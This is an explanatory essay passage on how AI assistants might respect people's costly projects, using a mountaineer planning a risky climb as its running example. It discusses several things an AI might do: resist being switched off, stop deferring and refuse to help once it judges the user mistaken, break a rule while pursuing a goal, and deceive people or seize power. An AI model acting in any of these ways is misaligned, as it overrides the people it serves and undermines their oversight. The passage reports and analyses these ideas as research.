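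### Telling an endorsed project from a regretted one

None of these experiments tested whether a model can distinguish a costly project that someone still endorses from one they regret. A good test would avoid published stories, which may be in the models' training data and are biased towards heroes. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are about to start something costly, such as an expedition, a new business or years of caring for a relative. Each participant would write down their reasons, the cost they expect and how likely they think they are to succeed.

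Two years later, the researchers would show participants how much money and time the project had actually taken and what else they could have done with them. They would then ask whether each person would choose the same again, knowing only what they had known at the start. This wording helps separate a bad decision from bad luck. The researchers would repeat the question some months later and keep only the people whose answer had not changed.

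A model would read the first record and a neutral account of what happened, with every later judgement removed. The researchers would then ask it to predict whether the person endorsed or regretted the project. They would need equal numbers of successes among the endorsed and regretted projects. If 80 of 100 endorsed projects had succeeded but only 20 of 100 regretted ones, a model could score 80% using only the outcome.

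To test explanation, researchers would ask the model whether the person would have accepted a substitute, such as an easier way to reach the goal or someone else to do the work. They would have asked participants the same question at the start, with real offers where possible. To test weighing, they would give the model only the first record and ask it for advice, wording the question both ways round. Friends and strangers could try the same tasks, which would show how much anyone can tell from the written record. A model might predict regret as well as a close friend does and still advise nearly everyone against their project.

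## Proposals for AI systems that must respect such values

A model that could predict which projects people will regret would still need a rule for whether to warn people, refuse to help them, or help them anyway. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, have proposed several approaches, which differ mainly in what they treat as a value and in who resolves conflicts between values.

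### What alignment researchers mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Most papers used preferences instead, typically by having people or other AI models pick the better of two answers. The table shows some of the findings and how often the annotators agreed on the answer to the question behind each one.

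| What the papers did | Share of papers | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Left values undefined | 79% | 75% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Described values without their social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last two rows deserve little weight because the annotators disagreed about nearly half the papers. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but agreement on the 15 questions they list averages about 70%.

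They chose the papers by starting from four influential ones, mainly about training AI systems on human feedback, and collecting 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations and kept the ones that were centrally about values. Human feedback usually takes the form of preferences, so papers that build on those four were likely to rely on preferences too. The sample also ends before much of the recent work on alternatives. It is good evidence about the best-known methods of those years, but weaker evidence about the whole field today.

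To compare the alternatives, suppose a climber asks an AI assistant to plan an attempt on an unclimbed face in the Himalaya, with one partner and no bottled oxygen. She puts her chance of dying at 1 in 50. She has two children, and she can't say what makes the climb worth the risk. An assistant trained only on preferences would give her the kind of answer people had rated highly, which might be an enthusiastic plan or a lecture.

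### An assistant that stays uncertain and asks

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, proposes keeping the utility function but leaving the machine uncertain about its contents. In 2016 he and his colleagues described what is now called an assistance game, a cooperative game between a person and a machine. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person knows the objective from the start, while the machine has only probabilities over possible objectives, which it updates whenever it sees the person act. The two then try to achieve as much of what the person wants as they can.

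Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the expedition is worth 10 to the climber, with the danger already counted, and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Staying at home is worth 0. The assistant can book the expedition at once, refuse to help, or describe the dangers and let her decide. If she always knows what is best for her, these options have the following values:

| Option | Expected value |
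|---|---|
| Book at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Let her decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The assistant therefore lets her decide. If it had been certain that the expedition was worth 10 to her, it would have gained nothing by asking. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards single answers that people rate highly and so discourages the assistant from asking what they meant.

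Similar reasoning applies to switching a machine off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a machine unsure what someone wants can treat their decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike. This gives it a reason to leave the switch working.

The result changes if the climber can be wrong about what is best for her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, either missing a good expedition or going on a bad one. Letting her decide is then worth 6 − 14e. If e is more than 3/7, or about 43%, this is below 0 and the assistant does better by refusing. An assistant that took her love of danger for a bias might therefore stop deferring to her. *AssistanceZero* notes that an assistance game needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, and that the models in earlier work can differ a lot from how real people behave.

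The climber may also not know her own objective yet. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from one round to the next, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant says can alter them. In a real conversation, a question about her children might change what the climber wants, and the assistant would have to judge whether changing her mind counted as helping her.

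Other researchers have tried to loosen the assumptions. Assistance games usually give each person a single utility function that ranks everything, which excludes options that are on a par and priorities that nothing can outweigh. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe systems must allow for both kinds of value. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that an assistant stay uncertain about a person's condition as well as her preferences. This would matter high on the mountain, where a lack of oxygen might cloud the climber's judgment and lead her to radio that she wants to continue.

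### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a general assistant should try to satisfy preferences at all. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything on a single scale, as when a driver trades time against tolls. In other cases, they argue, people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as courage and recklessness, so a system should learn how people use those concepts. It should also be able to represent goals that depend on a whole course of events. If a climber's goal is to climb a mountain without bottled oxygen, an assistant that added oxygen to her supplies to improve her chances would have misunderstood the goal.

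One proposal is to align an AI system with the norms of its role, in this case the ideal of a good assistant. Mountain guides already follow norms like these. A good guide would ask about a climber's experience, tell her honestly how often attempts on the summit end in death, and press her to agree on a turnaround time. He wouldn't need to calculate how much the summit was worth to her, and he wouldn't think it was his place to decide whether people should climb mountains. An assistant that followed the same norms could help her plan without having to infer her utility function.

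But a general assistant, unlike a guide, has no well-defined role. It could act like her doctor, who might try to talk her out of going, her accountant, who would ask who was paying, or an old friend, who might do all of these things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the norms. Her children and the pilots who might have to rescue her have a stake in whether she goes, and they might never agree with her about what a good assistant should do.

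One proposal for handling disagreement about values is to have many AI systems with different norms, instead of one that follows humanity's combined preferences. Mountaineers could then use an assistant designed for mountaineers. This would respect their way of life better than a single standard for everyone, but it would also let people choose assistants that never questioned them.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

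An assistant needs norms for how to behave, but it also needs a way to describe what the climber cares about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a list of preferences leaves out too much to do this. If someone puts her career before relationships, the list doesn't show whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure.

They call their alternative "thick models of value". A thick model restricts what can count as a value and records how values support one another, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. It is meant to separate values such as love and responsibility from habits, fads and addictions. They use "full-stack" to mean aligning institutions as well as AI systems, because companies and markets can distort a value that an assistant has understood correctly. For example, a company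 might reduce people's wish for friendship to a count of daily users, and then to a revenue target. A guiding company could similarly distort the value of mountaineering if it judged its assistant by how many clients reached the top.

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asked what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, because many people asked only for their views would say "pro-life" or "pro-choice". A criterion counts as a value if people use it in choosing and want it not merely as a means to something else.

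In a similar interview, the climber might say she looks for an elegant line up the face and wants the two of them to climb it by their own skill. She might also mention a sponsor, but the money would not count as one of her values because she wants it only to pay for the trip. The assistant could then suggest a safer season or another month of training, and rule out fixed ropes. Her answers would help it plan, even though she still couldn't justify the climb to anyone who didn't care about elegance or skill.

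Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse from changes caused by outside pressure. They suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, a climber corrects an omission if she used to think she should never turn back, and now thinks she should turn back if her partner is in trouble. If she starts taking bigger risks because they attract more viewers to her videos, outside pressure has probably changed her values.

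These judgements are easy in examples because the examples leave out complicating details. A wish to be the first to climb a mountain face could come from a love of exploration or a desire for fame, and a designer would have to decide whether the model should count it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They make this point against systems that record values as plain text, but it also applies to interviews by a language model. A climber who has never been able to explain why she climbs might accept the first well-worded reason the model offers.

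### Returning hard choices to people

Even an accurate description of the climber's values might not settle whether she should go. Chang's idea of parity describes such choices, and in *Human in the Loop!* she proposes that machines should recognise them and hand them back to people. She does not object in general to machines making decisions for people, and thinks they will do so more and more. But she argues that current designs leave no room for parity.

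The machine could more simply toss a coin. Chang argues that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, this is acceptable when a person is uncertain about them, when they cannot be compared, or when a vague word is causing the difficulty, but never in a hard choice. This seems right about a choice between two careers, but too permissive about uncertainty. If the climber doesn't know whether a slope will avalanche, she may still have good evidence that the ridge beside it is safer, and then she shouldn't toss a coin between them.

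Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how Chang and her team are trying to build such a system. In their main example, an algorithm compares job candidates and flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides what matters most for the post, and this decision settles the case and changes how the algorithm treats later candidates. The team is also working on an app for personal decisions. It identifies whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values at stake, and asks what she might be willing to commit to.

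With the climber, such an app might compare the expedition with a summer at home and report that the two are on a par. It would then ask which she was willing to commit to. If she chose the climb, the app would plan it. If she decided never to be away for a whole summer again, the app could treat that as settled when she next asked about an expedition. It would not have to discover a hidden preference she had held all along.

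The machine has to recognise a hard choice before it can return it to a person. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise hard choices. Wang also thinks keeping a person in the loop is not enough in many settings. For instance, a drone searching for an avalanche victim might have to choose between two signals while out of radio contact. The Oxford project is a one-year effort using "toy" models, so it can't yet show how well the idea works in practice.

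The comparison also depends on the developer's judgement. A cautious developer might decide that staying alive is plainly better than climbing a mountain, and the app would then never report a hard choice. A developer who admired climbers might build an app that reported one every time. Either app could leave every choice it classified as hard to the user and still impose its developer's view of which choices are hard.

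### Written principles

Developers can instead state such a view openly. Anthropic trains its models with a written constitution, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model judges possible answers against written principles, and training then makes the more compliant answers more likely. Written principles help with costly projects because a developer can state that adults may take risks with their own lives, even though behaviour can't show whether a climber's appetite for risk is a value or a mistake.

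Suppose a developer does write this, along with a principle that the assistant should care about its users' long-term welfare. Under the first principle, the assistant should help the climber, but the second gives it a reason to discourage her. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant has instructions to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing might help the student learn. They complain that bare text doesn't specify how such principles fit together, so a model has to interpret them afresh in each case, with no guarantee of consistency.

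The developer could add a rule that the assistant should warn people once and then help them. This would suit the climber, but it would not protect her partner, if he is a beginner who trusts her judgement, or the helicopter crew who might have to rescue them. An extra rule about danger to others might then make the assistant refuse to plan any roped climb, because one climber's fall can kill both. Edelman and colleagues warn about patches like this, whose effects on the other principles are hard to foresee. They think law works better because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. A developer could likewise add reasons, an order of priority and decided cases to the text, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

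According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined constitutional AI, training on human feedback, and crowdsourcing. They concluded that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives enough reason to think an AI's controversial answers are right, or makes those answers politically legitimate. People can reasonably disagree about whether the mother of two young children should attempt an unclimbed mountain face. Unlike a friend who gives her his own opinion, a company that writes an answer into a popular assistant gives the same advice to every parent who asks.

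### Whether an AI has to share human values

These proposals require an AI only to find out what the climber cares about and respond suitably, not to care about mountains itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that much more is necessary if AI systems come to shape the future. In *Value is Fragile*, published on Read the Sequences, he claims that a future whose guiding goals don't inherit human morality in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

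He thinks that losing even one component of human value could be enough. His best-known example is boredom. An AI designed to give people good experiences, but which did not account for boredom, might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

How much is lost by leaving out one component of value depends on how the components combine. Suppose the worth of a future depends on five things, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI achieves a full score on four but leaves out the fifth, scoring 0. It achieves four-fifths of the possible value if the scores add up, but none if they multiply. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also discusses value as a product of factors. The AI could eliminate the fifth thing without disliking it, because it would have no reason to devote resources to it and, if powerful, could use those resources elsewhere. Similarly, a planner that counted only safety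 and reaching the summit would send the climber up by helicopter, because it would give no weight to the climb itself.

Critics have replied that any capable agent will develop something like boredom, because an agent that always does the same thing never discovers a better one. Yudkowsky answers that most such agents would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then settle on the best option they had found. Even if the critics are right about boredom, their argument doesn't cover values that are no use to the agent. For example, it is hard to see why an AI would need to respect a dead climber's body in order to think well.

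Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another and did so by using their own brains as models, and that kindness grew out of this shortcut. For example, when we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we imagine the pain and wince. An AI starts without a brain like ours, so it must learn about people another way and may never develop this sympathy.

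They add that human kindness also depended on culture. The belief that all people are equal before God helped to end slavery, and they doubt that history had to go that way. They therefore see little hope in raising an AI like a child, because a child's upbringing works on a human brain. They acknowledge that their account of how empathy evolved is partly a guess, but their argument requires only that kindness depended on conditions that AI training does not reproduce.

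Language models complicate this because they are first trained on human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. He accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of such systems are strange.

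In the essay, written shortly before he started a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith grants that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result would be roughly worthless to us. But he argues that nobody should be trying to build an AI that they would trust to run the future without correction. He would rather have one that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it doesn't recognize cats exactly as people do. Likewise, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it refused to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually met.

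Such refusals would have to work like commitments. In Carlsmith's example, an agent that rejects lying will not lie now, even if its honesty will lead it to tell five lies later. It considers whether this act is a lie rather than how to minimise the number of lies in the world. The rescue squadron's rule against leaving its own man behind had the same form. So an AI might not need to share the rescuers' loyalty, but its restraint would need a similar structure.

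Carlsmith does not think this solves the problem. People will want AI systems to pursue some goals over years, and a system told to make money without breaking the law would make more if it broke the law. The more strongly it pursues the goal, the stronger its incentive to violate the prohibition, and it may find a harmful plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. Strange motives also make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in a new situation. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but he thinks relying on it with machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

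Carlsmith's answer seems sufficient for the climber's assistant, as long as the assistant understands what she wants well enough to avoid spoiling it. The assistant can provide weather forecasts without sharing her love of climbing. The answer is less adequate for the drone that has lost radio contact. Nobody is there to make the choice, so the drone's designers have to decide beforehand how much risk it should take for one stranded person, and their decision will reflect some view of what that person is owed. An obedient system would also help a fanatic as readily as a rescuer unless it had some standard of its own.

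### Motives that people might be better without

Some human motives would be no great loss, though the argument that value is fragile can make it sound as if all of them need protection. People often make their greatest efforts when they have an enemy to fear or hate, and many would happily give up the hatred. Contempt for outsiders has also inspired devotion, as it did in the Dutch woman who kept a shrine to Hitler. An AI that preserved all human motives would preserve this hatred and contempt as well.

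Hatred and rivalry might be difficult to remove without also removing things people value. The loyalty that sends a crew back for one of their own is a preference for some people over others, and so is a parent's love. Removing every such preference to get rid of hatred would also remove a great deal that people live for. But people can love their families without hating strangers, so these preferences are at least partly separable from hatred. Rivalry is a harder case. Without a wish to beat the Soviet Union, Kennedy might never have paid for a Moon landing, and it isn't obvious whether a world with less rivalry and no Moon landing would be better.

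The history of slavery is a reason not to fix human values at any particular date. A system that had preserved the values of slave-owning societies would have preserved slavery. Edelman and colleagues object that a model containing only preferences would record abolition as an arbitrary change of taste, even though people had moral reasons for it. Systems that respect human values therefore have to leave people able to criticise and change those values, including the ones behind costly projects. Future generations might conclude that nobody should risk death to climb a mountain, or that we were too timid.

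How a motive disappears also matters. Loewenstein gave up serious climbing when he had children. If an assistant had quietly left the dangerous routes out of his search results ten years earlier, he might have climbed less without ever deciding to.
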